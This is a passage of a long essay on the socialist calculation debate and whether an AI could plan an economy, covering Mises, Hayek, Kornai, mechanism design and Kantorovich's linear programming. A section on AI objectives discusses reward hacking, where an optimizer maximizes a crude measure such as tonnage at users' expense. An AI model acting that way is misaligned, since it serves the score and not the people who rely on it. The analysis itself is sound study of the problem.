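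A shadow price is a more promising substitute. It is the gain in the objective from one more unit of a scarce resource, and planners calculate it from the plan itself. Suppose they score plans in points, and find that losing a hectare of this land would cost 30 points, a tonne of steel 0.5 and an hour of labour 0.01. The valley route then saves 15,000 points in steel and labour and costs 21,000 in land, so they should build the tunnel. (This assumes that the railway is small compared with the economy. A project big enough to cause a steel shortage would change the values themselves.)

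Mises came close to this idea when he allowed that planners might value an input by working out how withdrawing it would affect people's needs. But he denied, with little explanation, that they could express the results as uniform prices. His argument fails as a claim about what is logically possible, because if the planners have one objective and know their resources and the available methods, the results are already in one unit.

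Planners would still have to get their figures from somewhere. Mises conceded that a completely static economy could manage without economic calculation, because planners could keep repeating the arrangement they inherited from the market. Real economies change, and in a later passage on Econlib he asked what use the prices of 1900 would be to a director in 1949. An AI could recalculate its shadow prices every night, but it would need to know what had changed that day.

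### Hayek and the tin market

Hayek (1945), in *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, argued that nobody ever has all the information needed to plan an economy. He accepted that a planner who did have it would face a problem "purely one of logic". He thought that such a planner would attach a value to each resource, much like a shadow price, to avoid redoing the whole plan after every small change.

Much of the knowledge a planner lacks concerns what Hayek called "the particular circumstances of time and place". A shipper knows which vessels are about to sail half empty. Somebody at a factory knows that a machine is idle, or that a shed holds spare stock that could cover a late delivery. Such facts may matter for only a few days, and statisticians lose them when they group different things together. A planner's material balance, for example, counts every tonne of steel the same, whatever its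 grade or location.

Hayek uses tin to illustrate how markets adjust to scarcity. If a source of tin fails or somebody finds a new use for it, tin becomes scarcer and its price rises. The people who use tin don't need to know the cause. They see the higher price and use less, perhaps by switching to another material, whose price then rises as well. People who use that material use less of it too, and the adjustment spreads to people who have never heard of the original cause.

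The argument can be set out like this:

1. Good economic decisions depend on facts about particular times and places.
2. Many different people hold these facts, which keep changing and include skills that their holders cannot fully describe.
3. A central authority cannot collect the facts in time to use them, whereas prices let people coordinate without anyone collecting them.

Hayek concluded that a planned economy would use less of a society's knowledge than a competitive one. Anyone proposing an AI planner would have to show that it can collect the facts in time to use them.

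Technology has weakened this argument more than the others. Hayek wrote that such knowledge by its nature could not enter into statistics, and he was right about statistical tables that sorted an economy into a few thousand rows. An AI system can keep a separate record for every machine and every ship. Gmeiner and Harper, in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Calculation*, write that gathering such knowledge is still difficult but far easier than it used to be. Factory equipment already reports its own condition, and phones infer their owners' preferences. But they conclude that the information available to AI was still too unreliable for planning even a small economy. If a system misjudges what one factory is using, it may send the wrong materials to that factory's customers, then draw more wrong conclusions from the resulting disruption.

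A planner would need more than data on shoppers. The economist Joseph Schumpeter had claimed that when consumers value consumer goods, they automatically value the means of production too. Hayek answered that this follows only for a mind that also knows the conditions of supply. A planner may know exactly how much people want wine and train journeys, but it can't work out the value of a valley that could be used for either without knowing how well vines grow there and what other land could be used instead.

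### Knowledge that nobody has yet

Hayek later went further. In a 1968 lecture, published in English as *Competition as a Discovery Procedure* (2002), he argued that competition brings to light facts that would otherwise remain unknown or unused. People hold races and examinations because they don't know the results in advance, and he thought they needed markets for the same reason. For example, even the people who live on a street don't know whether it will support a second noodle bar until somebody opens one.

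He applied this to skills as well. Much of a person's skill is the ability to notice certain conditions, and people may use that ability only once they learn from prices where to look. A government questionnaire would therefore miss it even if everyone answered honestly.

In the lecture, Hayek granted that an economy could produce more than a market does if all the knowledge anyone had or could acquire were in one computer, though he considered this standard unattainable. He also conceded that nobody can measure how well competition discovers unknown facts, because an observer would need to know those facts already. The available test is to compare societies that rely on competition with those that don't. Such societies differ in many other ways, so the comparison has the same difficulty as the Soviet record.

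In *Rivalry and Central Planning*, the American economist Don Lavoie (1985) restated the whole debate in terms of discovery, arguing that the two sides had addressed different questions. Lange had shown how a board might find prices that balance supply and demand when the goods and production methods are known. Mises and Hayek, as Lavoie read them, were asking how anyone comes to know the goods and methods. His answer was that people learn this through rivalry. When two firms plan to win the same customers, at least one of them must be wrong, and their competition reveals something that neither knew when it began. In *National Economic Planning*, a more accessible book published the same year, he called this argument the "knowledge problem", a name that is often credited to Hayek, according to Econlib.

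In this form the argument no longer depends on how fast a planner can gather data:

1. Some of the facts that a plan needs, such as what a new method will cost, become known only when somebody tries it.
2. Rivals who risk resources on conflicting guesses discover more of these facts than a single authority would.
3. Central planning replaces the rivals' plans with one plan.

The planner will therefore lack some useful knowledge even if it collects everything that anybody currently knows. An AI planner would have to discover as much as competing firms do, either by predicting the results of their experiments or by running its own.

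A planner could also experiment, for example by opening ten noodle bars on different streets and keeping full records of the ones that failed. Private owners rarely share such records with competitors. Competing firms' experiments are also expensive. Gmeiner and Harper cite estimates that about 40 percent of new consumer products fail, and only about half of the American businesses founded in 2012 lasted five years. They think markets do better than planners because losses force failed ventures to close quickly, so an AI planner would need an equally reliable way to stop its mistakes.

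New Left Review's *The Calculation Debate in the Age of Big Data* proposes that digital feedback systems could support better methods of discovery than prices and competition. That is possible, since people already learn a great deal from each other without buying or selling anything. The harder problem for a single planner is choosing which ideas to test. An inventor turned down by one bank can try another, or borrow from a cousin. If the only planner turns her down, nobody tests the idea, and the planner never learns whether the refusal was a mistake.

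### Owners or independent bidders

Lavoie's emphasis on rivalry raises the question of whether prices require private ownership, as Mises argued. If prices come from competing bids, perhaps the bidders don't have to own anything. The state could keep the mines and steelworks but let their managers trade with one another.

Mises rejected the idea that syndicates under socialism could form prices by trading with one another. When a coal syndicate supplies an iron syndicate, he wrote, no price can form unless each owns its means of production, and then the system is no longer socialist. He asserts this more than he proves it. He gives a better reason in his discussion of managers, where he argues that a manager without property bears only moral responsibility for a loss, while an owner loses money. Mises thought a successful businessman who moved to a state enterprise would soon become a bureaucrat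 because of his new position, even if he was as able as before.

This argument depends more on losses than on legal ownership. An iron manager's bid for coal shows how much she needs it only if she must give something up to make the bid. She does give something up if she has a fixed budget and will lose her job when it runs out, even if she owns nothing. A private owner who expects the government to cover his debts may give up nothing. The argument therefore seems to require independent bidders who face real losses, and private ownership is one common way to get them.

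China offers some support for this reading. Gmeiner and Harper note that China grew fast with weak property rights, partly by letting enterprises sell freely whatever they produced beyond their state obligations. They think this counts against Mises's view of ownership but leaves Hayek's argument largely intact, since local managers made many of the decisions. But China also allowed a great deal of private business, so its growth can't show that rivalry between state enterprises would have been enough.

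Science, Hayek's favourite comparison for market competition, supports the same conclusion, since researchers compete to make discoveries without owning the facts they find. But he noted that scientific results stay true long enough for others to check them, while the chance to fill a half-empty ship is gone once it sails.

An AI planner could imitate rivalry by giving many AI agents separate budgets and letting them bid for state-owned steel. Their bids could combine what each agent had observed locally. But if all the agents were copies of one model, they would probably share many of its assumptions and blind spots. They could all make the same mistake about railways at once, and a thousand of them might disagree less than five rival railway companies would.

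### Old arguments against new planners

Businesspeople as well as socialists have revived the case for planning. P2P Foundation's *Computer Advances Cannot Replace the Market-Based Discovery Process* quotes Jack Ma, the founder of the Chinese internet company Alibaba, who predicted that planned economies would grow over the next three decades because access to all kinds of data might let people "find the invisible hand of the market".

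Boettke and Candela (2023), in *On the feasibility of technosocialism*, reject the idea that computers have made a socialist economy workable. They argue that more computing power cannot replace competitive discovery. Engineers can always list many methods that would physically work, they say, and the economic problem is to find the few worth using. In their view, models of technosocialism assume that somebody has already found them. The interviewer in Mercatus Center's *Pete Boettke on Austrian Economics and the Knowledge Problem* recalls Acemoglu suggesting, to the contrary, that AI might have changed Hayek's conclusion.

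Dapprich and Greenwood (2024) give the most direct reply in *Cybersocialism and the Future of the Socialist Calculation Debate*. Dapprich designed one of the criticized planning models, so he is defending his own work. He and Greenwood point out that a planning program can start with a long list of workable methods and select the economical ones. In the railway example, the planners would enter both routes and the program would select one.

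Dapprich and Greenwood also argue that shadow prices could help people discover new methods, much as market prices do. Suppose the planner publishes a value of 30 points for each hectare of farmland. An engineer who knows about an abandoned quarry can then propose a third route through it and show that it would save land worth thousands of points. The engineer can do this without knowing why farmland is scarce, even if the planner has never heard of the quarry. Dapprich and Greenwood say that Austrian critics have not considered this possibility.

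Their reply refutes the charge that planning programs cannot sort good methods from bad ones, but it is less successful on discovery. As they acknowledge, Dapprich's model works with totals for whole sectors rather than with particular firms and places, and it does not explain why the engineer would bother to propose anything. Errors are also harder to correct under planning. If the market price of land is too low, someone who realizes this can profit by buying it, which pushes the price up. A mistaken shadow price stays wrong until somebody corrects the planner's data, and the person who knows about the mistake may gain by keeping quiet.

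Boettke and Candela also ask how a planner would discover changing consumer preferences. Dapprich and Greenwood answer that shoppers would reveal them through their purchases, much as in Cockshott and Cottrell's scheme. This should work well for apples and coats, but for products nobody has yet made, the planner would still have to guess, as entrepreneurs do.

Gmeiner and Harper argue that an AI optimizer needs an objective before it can begin, and that a planner needs a way to detect departures from the plan. An entrepreneur does something nobody has succeeded in doing before, so a system that checks for compliance would flag it as a fault. Officials may then shut the venture down. If the system instead identifies the venture as valuable and expands it, the founder loses control and future founders have less reason to try.

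A designer could avoid much of this by telling the system to leave small ventures alone. Gmeiner and Harper reply that a successful venture would come under the planner's control as it grew. The designer could exempt large ventures too, but the economy would then have a private sector, and the AI would no longer be planning all of it.

They add that an AI with perfect information still could not find the "highest and best use" of a resource, because it would serve its own goals, while a market gives the resource to whoever pays most. But the person who pays most for a boat may just be the richest, and a society that would rather build ambulances has not miscalculated. Gmeiner and Harper's proposed test, that an AI's results should be indistinguishable from a market's, also assumes that the market's result is the right one. Hayek used a more practical standard, judging markets against what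 other available methods could achieve, and an AI planner should be judged the same way.

In *An Agent-Based Approach to the Limits of Economic Planning*, the philosopher Emanuele Martinelli argues that AI planning is impossible in principle. The paper distinguishes three kinds of agent. A speed camera is merely active, because it responds to a car in a fixed way. A chess program is reactive, because it chooses its own moves toward a goal somebody else has set. A person who abruptly leaves the office to walk by a lake is proactive, because she has given herself a new goal. Martinelli argues that entrepreneurs drive markets by acting proactively, and that a planned economy would contain only managers and machines pursuing the plan's goals.

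The argument depends on AI never becoming proactive. Martinelli acknowledges in a footnote that artificial general intelligence might supply what is missing, but he assumes that such intelligence is impossible in principle, partly because nobody can model the complexity of the human mind. An assumption this important needs more defense than a footnote. The distinction also looks less clear in business than in his example of the lake. Entrepreneurs often pursue a fairly fixed goal, profit, by means that nobody expected, much as a chess program pursues victory. If an AI system can find a product that people turn out to want, it hardly matters for the economy whether the system chose its goal freely. One such system still might not replace many rivals, but that is Lavoie's objection, and it applies to human planners too.

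In July 2026 the AI company Thinking Machines sided with Hayek in *The Future Worth Building Is Human*. The company attributes the failure of central planning to the kind of knowledge production requires, which it calls "tacit, local, fleeting, and held privately", rather than to a lack of intelligence. It expects a centralized AI to have the same trouble, and concludes that organizations should continually adapt AI models to their own knowledge. The company has a commercial interest in this conclusion because it builds tools for customizing models, and it acknowledges that it benefits when customers use them to exploit their particular advantages.

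Thinking Machines accepts that AI can advance quickly without people in chess and mathematics, where the goal is fixed and easy to state and no relevant facts are hidden. A restaurant is different because its chef pursues several goals at once and keeps revising what she knows as customers respond. The company also cites Toyota, which in 2014 put skilled craftsmen back on its production lines so that people would keep learning things they could teach the machines.

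The best reply, from Brynjolfsson and Hitzig, is that AI can pick up tacit knowledge from recordings of skilled people at work. A system could track the chef's hands, measure the temperature of the pan and record which plates come back empty. It may learn when to take the sauce off the heat even though neither it nor the chef can state the rule. Gmeiner and Harper similarly note that a learning system could infer what officials really want from how they change its recommendations. Tacit knowledge is therefore a weaker barrier to an AI planner than it was to Gosplan, which worked from written reports.

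Recordings of the chef's past work show what she did with the ingredients she had, but they may reveal little about what she would do if butter doubled in price. And if the machine replaces her, it can no longer learn from her, so it would have to cook for customers itself and learn from their reactions. A system that did this in thousands of kitchens might learn faster than any chef, since it could use what it learned in one kitchen in all the others. Thinking Machines' argument does not clearly count against such a system, because the machines would be producing local knowledge as well as collecting it.

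A planner may not be able to collect knowledge that people prefer to keep to themselves. For example, a chef who plans to open her own restaurant next year has good reason not to cook her best dish on camera.

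## The case that the targets and incentives were at fault

People who hold the target view think Soviet planning failed mainly because of its targets and incentives. They think planners could have done much better with the same knowledge and the same hand calculations if they had not paid people to reach figures that left out much of what mattered. A chef who keeps her best dish off camera has a similar incentive problem, since she knows how to cook the dish but has no reason to share it, and faster computers won't give her one.

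### Every unit leaves something out

Alec Nove, the economist who counted the 12 million products, was writing about this by 1958, in *The problem of "success indicators" in Soviet industry*. "Success indicator" was the Western economists' term for a plan target. Gosplan could not order millions of products one at a time, so it ordered totals, each measured in some unit. Nove argued that every unit encourages some kind of waste. A target in tonnes rewards heavy goods and penalizes a factory that saves material. A target in rubles rewards expensive goods made from expensive materials. A factory can most easily meet a target for the number of items by making small, simple ones. Soviet transport enterprises had targets in tonne-kilometres, which encouraged them to carry heavy loads a long way.

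Suppose builders need roofing sheet one millimetre thick. A mill with a target in tonnes can roll the sheet two millimetres thick and fulfil its plan with half the area. If Gosplan changes the target to square metres, the mill will roll the sheet as thin as its machines allow, because thinner sheet yields more area from a limited steel ration. If the target is in rubles, the mill can add an expensive coating that the builders don't need. Planners could set all three targets at once, but the mill would then need to know how many tonnes it may give up for each extra square metre.

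Nove saw a contradiction in these examples. Managers had a duty to obey the plan because it supposedly reflected society's needs, yet the planners could not know each customer's detailed needs. Producers and customers had to settle the details between themselves, and those details had to add up to a total that Gosplan had already fixed. If builders needed 80 tonnes of sheet and the plan required 100, the easiest way to reach the total was to make the sheet thicker.

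This explanation overlaps with the view that planners lacked knowledge, since a planner who knew every customer's order would not need to measure output in tonnes. But a rough total that does little harm as a forecast becomes harmful once a manager's bonus depends on it. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure becomes a worse guide to what people want once they use it as a target.

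A Politburo member who looked only at total industrial output for 1977 would have missed the shortfalls in many individual commodities. Reported output grew by 5.7 percent, just above the planned 5.6, and all but two industrial ministries fulfilled their plans. Yet according to the CIA, more than two-thirds of the commodities with published figures fell short of their targets. Some of those targets may simply have been too high.

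### Rewarding quantity at the expense of quality

The same problem can arise under any employer. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, modelled a worker who divides her effort among several tasks, only some of which her employer can measure. They assumed that effort on one task makes effort on the others more tiring, and that most people will do some work for a fixed wage.

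Suppose a worker makes steel tubes and also checks them for cracks. For a fixed wage, she will work eight hours and split the time however her manager asks. The value of a day's work is the hours she spends making tubes multiplied by the hours she spends checking them, so unchecked tubes are worthless. With four hours on each, the day is worth 16. If the manager instead pays her for each tube, she works ten hours and spends all of them making tubes. She makes two and a half times as many, but the day is worth 10 × 0 = 0.

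Holmstrom and Milgrom proved that when the unmeasured task is essential, as it is here, the best contract has no bonus at all. If the unmeasured task is useful but not essential, and the employer can measure quantity exactly, the best bonus for an extra unit of effort on quantity is

*b* = *v* − *dw*,

where *v* is the value of that effort, *w* is the value of a unit of effort on quality, and *d* is how much effort on quality the worker gives up in order to supply it. Let *v* be 10 rubles and *w* be 15. If quantity and quality don't compete for her effort (*d* = 0), the manager should pay the full 10 rubles. If each extra unit of effort on quantity costs half a unit on quality, the bonus should fall to 2.50. If it costs a whole unit, the answer is −5, and the manager should discourage her from making more tubes.

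By this reasoning, the bonuses that Soviet managers earned for reaching the plan were probably far too large, given how badly the targets measured quality. Capitalist firms are often more careful. Holmstrom and Milgrom reported that managers of restaurants owned by the American fast-food chains typically received no bonus for sales or profit. Franchisees, who run restaurants under the same brands, kept at least 90 cents of each extra dollar of sales, but they also owned the restaurant's future earnings, so neglecting the kitchen would reduce their own income later. Soviet managers were rewarded for reaching the plan somewhat like franchisees were for selling more, but they had no stake in their enterprise's future earnings.

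### Enterprises that could not go broke

The Hungarian economist János Kornai, who spent most of his career inside a planned economy, thought its central weakness was the state's habit of covering losses. In *The Soft Budget Constraint*, Kornai (1986) wrote that an enterprise has a soft budget constraint when it can spend more than it earns because someone else, usually the state, will pay. The state may pay through subsidies, tax exemptions or easy credit. The more an enterprise expects to be rescued, the softer its budget constraint.

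Hoarding is cheap for a factory that expects the ministry to cover its bills. Suppose a spare pile of steel costs 1,000 rubles a month to finance and store, and saves the factory an average of 400 rubles a month by preventing stoppages. The factory would not keep the pile if it had to pay the full cost itself. But if it sees an 80 percent chance that the ministry will pay, it expects to bear only 200 rubles a month, so it keeps the pile and would like to add more.

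Now suppose ten such factories each need 10 tonnes of steel a month and the mills make 100. That is exactly enough, but each factory orders 12 tonnes to build up a reserve, so the orders come to 120 and some factories go short. The factories conclude that deliveries are unreliable and order 15 tonnes next time. A higher price would not discourage them much, because they don't expect to pay it. More steel would help only until they decided to hold larger reserves. The country can therefore have a permanent steel shortage even though it produces as much steel as its factories use.

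Kornai wrote only that soft budgets may cause excess demand under certain conditions, and some critics attribute most of the shortage to the state's push for fast growth. In Robert Allen's model, soft budgets raised output in the 1930s by putting idle rural workers into factories. Once nobody was idle, the extra demand mostly made the queues longer.

The New York Review of Books contrasts Hayek's emphasis on knowledge with Kornai's on incentives. Some of Hayek's followers deny that incentives were the root problem. *János Kornai, the Austrians, and the political and economic analysis of socialism* treats soft budgets as a consequence of the limits on what anyone can know when decisions are made without markets. This is partly right, because a ministry without meaningful prices can't easily tell a badly run factory from a good one that received the wrong steel, so it has no sound basis for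 closing either. But ignorance can't be the whole explanation, because governments in market economies also rescue banks and carmakers that they know have been badly run.

### Making honesty pay

In work he began publishing in 1960, the economist Leonid Hurwicz asked how a planner should decide when the decision depends on information that many people hold, according to VoxEU. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Mechanism Design Theory* (2007) describes how he treated every economic system as a mechanism in which people send messages and a fixed rule turns them into an outcome. In 1972 he added that people will send whatever message suits them. A mechanism is incentive-compatible if each person does best by reporting honestly, whatever the others report.

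Under Gosplan, a factory that admitted how much it could make got a harder target, so factories had a reason to understate their capacity. Better statistics would not have solved the problem. As the statistician Cosma Shalizi points out in *In Soviet Union, Optimization Problem Solves You* (2012), planners can use mathematics to allow for random errors in their data, but it gives them no good way of dealing with lies.

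Hurwicz's successors looked for rules that would make lying pointless. One such set of rules, the Clarke-Groves mechanism, works for shared projects such as a railway. Suppose the railway costs 100 and is worth 50, 40 and 30 to three enterprises. Each reports a value, and if the reports add up to more than 100, the planner builds the railway and charges each enterprise the cost minus what the other two reported. If all three report their true values, they pay 30, 20 and 10.

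The first enterprise cannot reduce its fee of 30 by understating the railway's value, because the fee depends only on the other reports. If it reports 20 instead of 50, the total falls to 90, the planner cancels the railway, and the enterprise loses a net gain of 20. Exaggerating doesn't help either, because it changes the decision only when the railway isn't worth building, and then the fee would exceed the enterprise's benefit. One weakness of the scheme is that the fees total only 60, so someone else has to pay the other 40. The scheme also requires enterprises to bear the cost of their fees, because an enterprise whose ministry will pay can exaggerate the railway's value without risk.

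Hurwicz also proved that in an ordinary exchange economy, no incentive-compatible mechanism that people join voluntarily can be fully efficient. This result applies to markets as well as planners. In an example from *Perspectives on Mechanism Design in Economic Theory* (Myerson 2007), a buyer and a seller each know privately what an object is worth to them, and even the best possible rules prevent a worthwhile sale one time in twelve.

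Roger Myerson, who shared the 2007 Nobel prize with Hurwicz, found that socialism does badly when managers' effort is hidden. Suppose a project costs 100 and returns 240 if it succeeds and nothing if it fails. A careful manager succeeds half the time. A manager who abuses his position succeeds a quarter of the time but gets private benefits worth 30. Because care raises the chance of success by only 25 percentage points, the manager must be 120 better off after success than after failure to make up for the lost private benefits. If he has no money of his own, the state must promise him 120 for success, or 60 on average. The project earns only 20 on average before his pay, so the state loses 40. If he stands to lose 40 of his own money when the project fails, a reward of 80 for success is enough and the state breaks even on average.

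Soviet managers had no such fortunes to lose, so they lacked an owner's reason to work carefully. Myerson concludes that Soviet industrialization may have required either a privileged class of managers or forced labour. But he finds a possible advantage for socialism when managers' ability is hidden. An incompetent manager has no reason to pretend to be good if running a project brings him no extra money, whereas under capitalism the pretence could make him rich.

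### From plan targets to AI objectives

People often draw the lesson for AI that a stronger optimizer does more harm when its objective is faulty. Suppose a planner scores tube production plans by weight. One plan produces 100 tonnes of tubes worth 90 to the people who use them. Another produces 110 tonnes worth 95. A third produces 140 tonnes worth only 20, because the tube walls are so thick that hardly any liquid can get through. A planner with time to compare only the first two will choose the second, which is also better for users. A faster planner that compares all three will choose the third, even though it is worth the least to them.

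Extra computing power helps as long as weight and usefulness rise together, but it hurts once the search reaches plans that add weight without adding usefulness. An economy has an enormous number of possible plans, so some will probably score well without serving the real aim. AI researchers call it reward hacking when a system scores well on its training or test measure without doing what its designers wanted. How soon extra searching starts to hurt depends on the measure, and Soviet history can't settle the question because Gosplan never searched very hard.

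The Soviet record is good evidence about what thousands of people do when their bonuses depend on a bad measure, since factory managers did most of the optimizing. It is much weaker evidence about one powerful system pursuing a bad measure from the top. Such a system might be more dangerous in one respect, because a network of obedient machines might carry out the kind of senseless instructions that Soviet managers and ministries often ignored or amended.

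An AI planner might also run the factories itself, with no human managers to reward or punish. Much of the target view would then no longer apply. Machines with no interests of their own would have no reason to understate their capacity or hoard steel, so Hurwicz's and Kornai's problems would shrink, though households and foreign suppliers would still have reasons to mislead the planner. Both problems could return inside the system if its designers split it into many agents and scored each on its own output.

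Nove's problem would remain, since thick sheet helps maximize tonnes whether a manager or a machine makes the decisions. Much of the multitask problem would remain too, even though a machine doesn't get tired like Holmstrom and Milgrom's worker, who neglects quality because effort tires her. A factory has limited machine-hours, and a system that scores tubes by number will use none of those hours to check for cracks unless cracked tubes lower the count.

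Today's AI systems, unlike a simple optimizing program, can usually tell that someone who asks for tubes wants tubes that work. This understanding prevents the harm only if the system acts on it even when doing so lowers its score. The Soviet manager also knew that his customers wanted usable tubes, but he made heavy ones because the plan paid for weight. If designers can build a system that acts on what people mean, they can give it instructions in ordinary language and have it ask about doubtful cases, and much of Nove's argument loses its force. Even then, a planner cannot work out what "society" meant by an instruction if people disagree about whether they want more shoes or more tractors.

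In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Shalizi and the political scientist Henry Farrell put less weight on optimization. They describe markets, bureaucracies and AI models as "social technologies" that make a complicated world manageable by discarding information. A price reduces everything about tin to one number, a ministry's table reduces a factory to its tonnage, and a language model compresses an enormous body of text. The choice of what to discard often helps one group at another's expense. In nineteenth-century Chicago, traders sorted grain into a few broad grades so that buyers wouldn't have to inspect every load. Grain elevator owners could then add as much poor grain to good grain as the better grade allowed, and farmers felt cheated by a system they found hard to argue with.

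Farrell and Shalizi accept that AI could be remarkably good at combining records scattered across a large organization, which would ease Hayek's problem. They expect it to lose other information, especially about unusual cases, because statistical models trade accuracy in rare situations for accuracy in common ones. They also don't think it will end the contest between officials and their superiors. Chinese leaders have rewarded provincial officials for economic growth, and officials have responded by manipulating the figures. If leaders ask a language model for reports instead, officials can manipulate the documents it reads.

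They object to handing government to an optimizer because of conflicting goals as well as bad data. The Work Projects Administration, an American relief agency of the 1930s, had to choose between helping the unemployed immediately and stimulating the wider economy, and no calculation could determine how to weigh one against the other. They add that language models aren't optimizers anyway, although an optimizer adjusts them during training. That is a fair warning against treating every AI as a perfect maximizer, but it is less reassuring about a planned economy, because a language model can write and run an optimizing program, and that program will need an objective.

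### Why most firms get away with crude targets

Supporters of the knowledge view can fairly reply that capitalist firms use crude targets too. They pay salespeople by the sale and some factory workers by the piece, and profit is a narrow measure of what a firm does for anyone. Yet most of them don't fill warehouses with unusable tubes. A tube maker that did so would lose its customers to a rival and have to change its targets or close. On this account, the Soviet Union's main trouble was that nothing outside the plan corrected its bad targets.

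Shalizi, a market socialist, largely agrees. He writes that planning works inside firms because profit gives them an objective that is "both unambiguous and blinkered", and he regards what sells and what doesn't as the essential feedback. A whole economy has no ready-made objective, and in his notebook *Planned Economies* (2021) he calls finding one a "hard, hard political problem".

The reply fits cases where that discipline is missing. Holmstrom and Milgrom discuss critics of paying American teachers by their pupils' test scores, who feared that teachers would neglect curiosity and writing to drill whatever was on the test. A school that does this may not lose any pupils. Markets also correct only the mistakes that paying customers notice. Customers may never learn that a tube maker poisons a river, and, as Shalizi points out, people without money have little influence over what firms produce.

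A different remedy is to use computers to replace targets in tonnes with exact specifications for each order. That would remove many of the distortions Nove described, but someone would still have to check the deliveries, and the obvious person is the builder who receives the tubes. Soviet users had little influence over what factories made, as Leonid Brezhnev complained. An AI planner could give users more influence by crediting factories only for tubes that builders accept. But a builder with a deadline and no other supplier may well accept bad tubes rather than wait for good ones.

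## Can a plan for a whole economy be computed?

Even if every factory reports honestly and the country has agreed on what it wants, planners still have to find a plan that makes good use of its machines, materials and workers. A large economy has far more possible plans than anyone could list. Whether a computer can find a good one is partly a mathematical question, and Soviet work on it began with a problem in plywood production.

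### Eight machines and five kinds of wood

In the late 1930s, engineers from the Soviet Plywood Trust brought a problem to Leonid Kantorovich, a young mathematics professor in Leningrad. They had eight peeling machines that could each peel any of five kinds of wood, at different speeds. The plan called for the five kinds in fixed proportions of 10, 12, 28, 36 and 14 percent. The engineers wanted to divide each machine's day to get as much wood as possible in those proportions.

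The problem has 40 unknowns, one for each pairing of a machine with a kind of wood. In *Mathematical Methods of Organizing and Planning Production*, the English translation of a 1939 booklet, Kantorovich (1960) writes *h* for the share of its day that a machine spends on one kind of wood and *a* for the amount of that wood it would peel in a full day, so the machine peels *a* × *h*. Each machine's shares must add up to 1, none can be negative, and the totals for each kind of wood must match the required proportions. The objective and all the limits use only sums of the unknowns multiplied by fixed numbers, which makes this a linear programming problem.

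Standard calculus could have required solving millions of systems of equations. Kantorovich instead gave each kind of wood a trial price, assigned each machine the wood that it would earn the most from at those prices, and raised the price of any wood in short supply. The best plan yielded 4.8 percent more than having every machine peel the required mixture. The gain was small because a machine that was fast with one kind of wood was usually fast with the others. In another of his examples, with lathes and milling machines that differed more, output rose from 77 finished sets to 86.

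Gardner (1990), in *L. V. Kantorovich*, reduces the problem to two machines and two types of wood, wanted in equal amounts. In a full day, the machines can peel:

| | Type 1 only | Type 2 only |
|---|---|---|
| Machine 1 | 10 | 10 |
| Machine 2 | 20 | 40 |

If each machine peels equal amounts of both types, machine 1 makes 5 pairs and machine 2 makes 13.3, for a total of 18.3. But machine 2 could peel two units of type 2 in the time it takes to peel one of type 1, while machine 1 could peel only one. Machine 1 should therefore peel only type 1, which yields 10 units. Machine 2 should spend half the day on each type, which yields 10 of type 1 and 20 of type 2. (Gardner's article swaps these last two figures.) The factory then gets 20 pairs.

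The shadow prices come from machine 2's trade-off. It can swap one unit of type 1 for two of type 2, so type 1 is worth twice as much. If the prices are 2 and 1, a pair is worth 3. A day of machine 1 produces 10 units of type 1, which are worth 20, or 6.67 pairs. An extra day of machine 1 would add the same number of pairs. Machine 1 would then supply 20 units of type 1, and machine 2 could peel 6.67 of type 1 and 26.67 of type 2, making 26.67 pairs in total.

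### What the prices can and cannot do

At these prices, the operator of machine 1 can choose correctly without seeing the rest of the plan, because type 1 earns 20 a day and type 2 earns 10. Kantorovich also pointed out that if the relative prices of two parts differ between two workshops, the workshops may be able to produce more in total by exchanging some of their work. He added that planners can use the prices to estimate how much output they would lose by departing slightly from the best plan.

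The prices depend on the planner's objective. If the planner wanted the same machines to produce nine units of type 2 for each unit of type 1, machine 2 would peel only type 2, machine 1 would divide its time, and the two types would be worth the same.

They also depend on honest data. Suppose the manager of machine 2 falsely claims that it can peel only 30 units of type 2 a day. The planner will calculate that the factory can make at most 18 pairs, and will value type 1 at 1.5 times type 2 instead of twice. Machine 2 can actually do its part of that plan in 85 percent of the day, but the planner can't tell from the calculation that the manager lied.

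Even correct prices don't fully determine the plan. At prices of 2 and 1, machine 2 earns 40 a day whether it peels type 1, type 2 or any mixture. The factory gets 10 pairs and 30 spare units if the operator chooses only type 2, but no pairs if the operator chooses only type 1. Someone has to tell the operator how much of each type to peel, or keep adjusting the prices as stocks build up. Lange's planning board would have had the same difficulty in any industry where the cost of another unit stays constant as output grows.

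### What Gosplan made of it

Kantorovich soon saw that the method might work for a whole country. In 1942 he wrote a longer, less mathematical account, and his friend Sergei Sobolev, a prominent mathematician, sent it to Gosplan. Boldyrev and Düppe describe the response in *Programming the USSR*. By Kantorovich's account, a statistician at a Gosplan meeting objected that "the fascist Pareto" (the Italian economist Vilfredo Pareto) also talked about an optimum. In 1944 the head of Gosplan's statistical agency wrote that Gosplan could make no practical use of the proposals. Kantorovich judged it dangerous to continue and went back to mathematics.

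His supporters tried again after Stalin's death. In 1954 a vice rector of Leningrad University told the Soviet premier that optimization would raise national output by at least 50 to 70 percent, though the plywood result gave little support for that claim. Gosplan's economists replied that the method contradicted Marx's labour theory of value because it treated inputs other than labour as sources of value. They also said it needed too much information and computing capacity. But they accepted it for freight and for cutting materials, as long as local and industrial authorities used it and Gosplan did not have to.

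Kantorovich renamed his prices "objectively determined valuations" and insisted that they were compatible with Marx. Orthodox economists attacked his 1959 book in Gosplan's journal, and fourteen of them signed a letter opposing his nomination for the Lenin Prize, the highest Soviet scientific honour. He finally shared the prize in 1965, and ten years later shared the Nobel prize in economics with Tjalling Koopmans, who had developed similar methods in the United States.

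Despite these honours, the method was not used much. Gardner reports that applications stayed mostly in transport and related problems, although a railway-car plant had used the method to halve its scrap. Some enthusiasts in the 1960s hoped to compute the national plan in Moscow, which opponents called "computomania". Kantorovich did not share this hope, and by the 1970s he was working mainly on smaller problems. Boldyrev and Düppe quote his later complaint that the number of industries using such calculations had fallen by half between two five-year plans.

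A shortage of computers does not explain all of this. A colleague of Kantorovich's solved the plywood problem without a computer, and thousands of Soviet workshops must have had problems of a similar size. In 1939 Kantorovich considered the objection that officials could not change allocations of materials mid-quarter. He was sure they would change the procedure once they saw the benefits, but he was largely wrong. Gosplan's economists were right, though, that no computer of 1954 could compute the national plan.

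### A thousand years of computing

A national plan can have the same form as the plywood problem, with far more unknowns. Let *y* list how much of each product to make, *v* what a unit of each is worth to the planners, *x* the available resources, and the table *C* the resources a unit of each product uses up. Planners then want the *y* that makes the total value, *v* · *y*, as large as possible while the resources used, *Cy*, stay within *x*.

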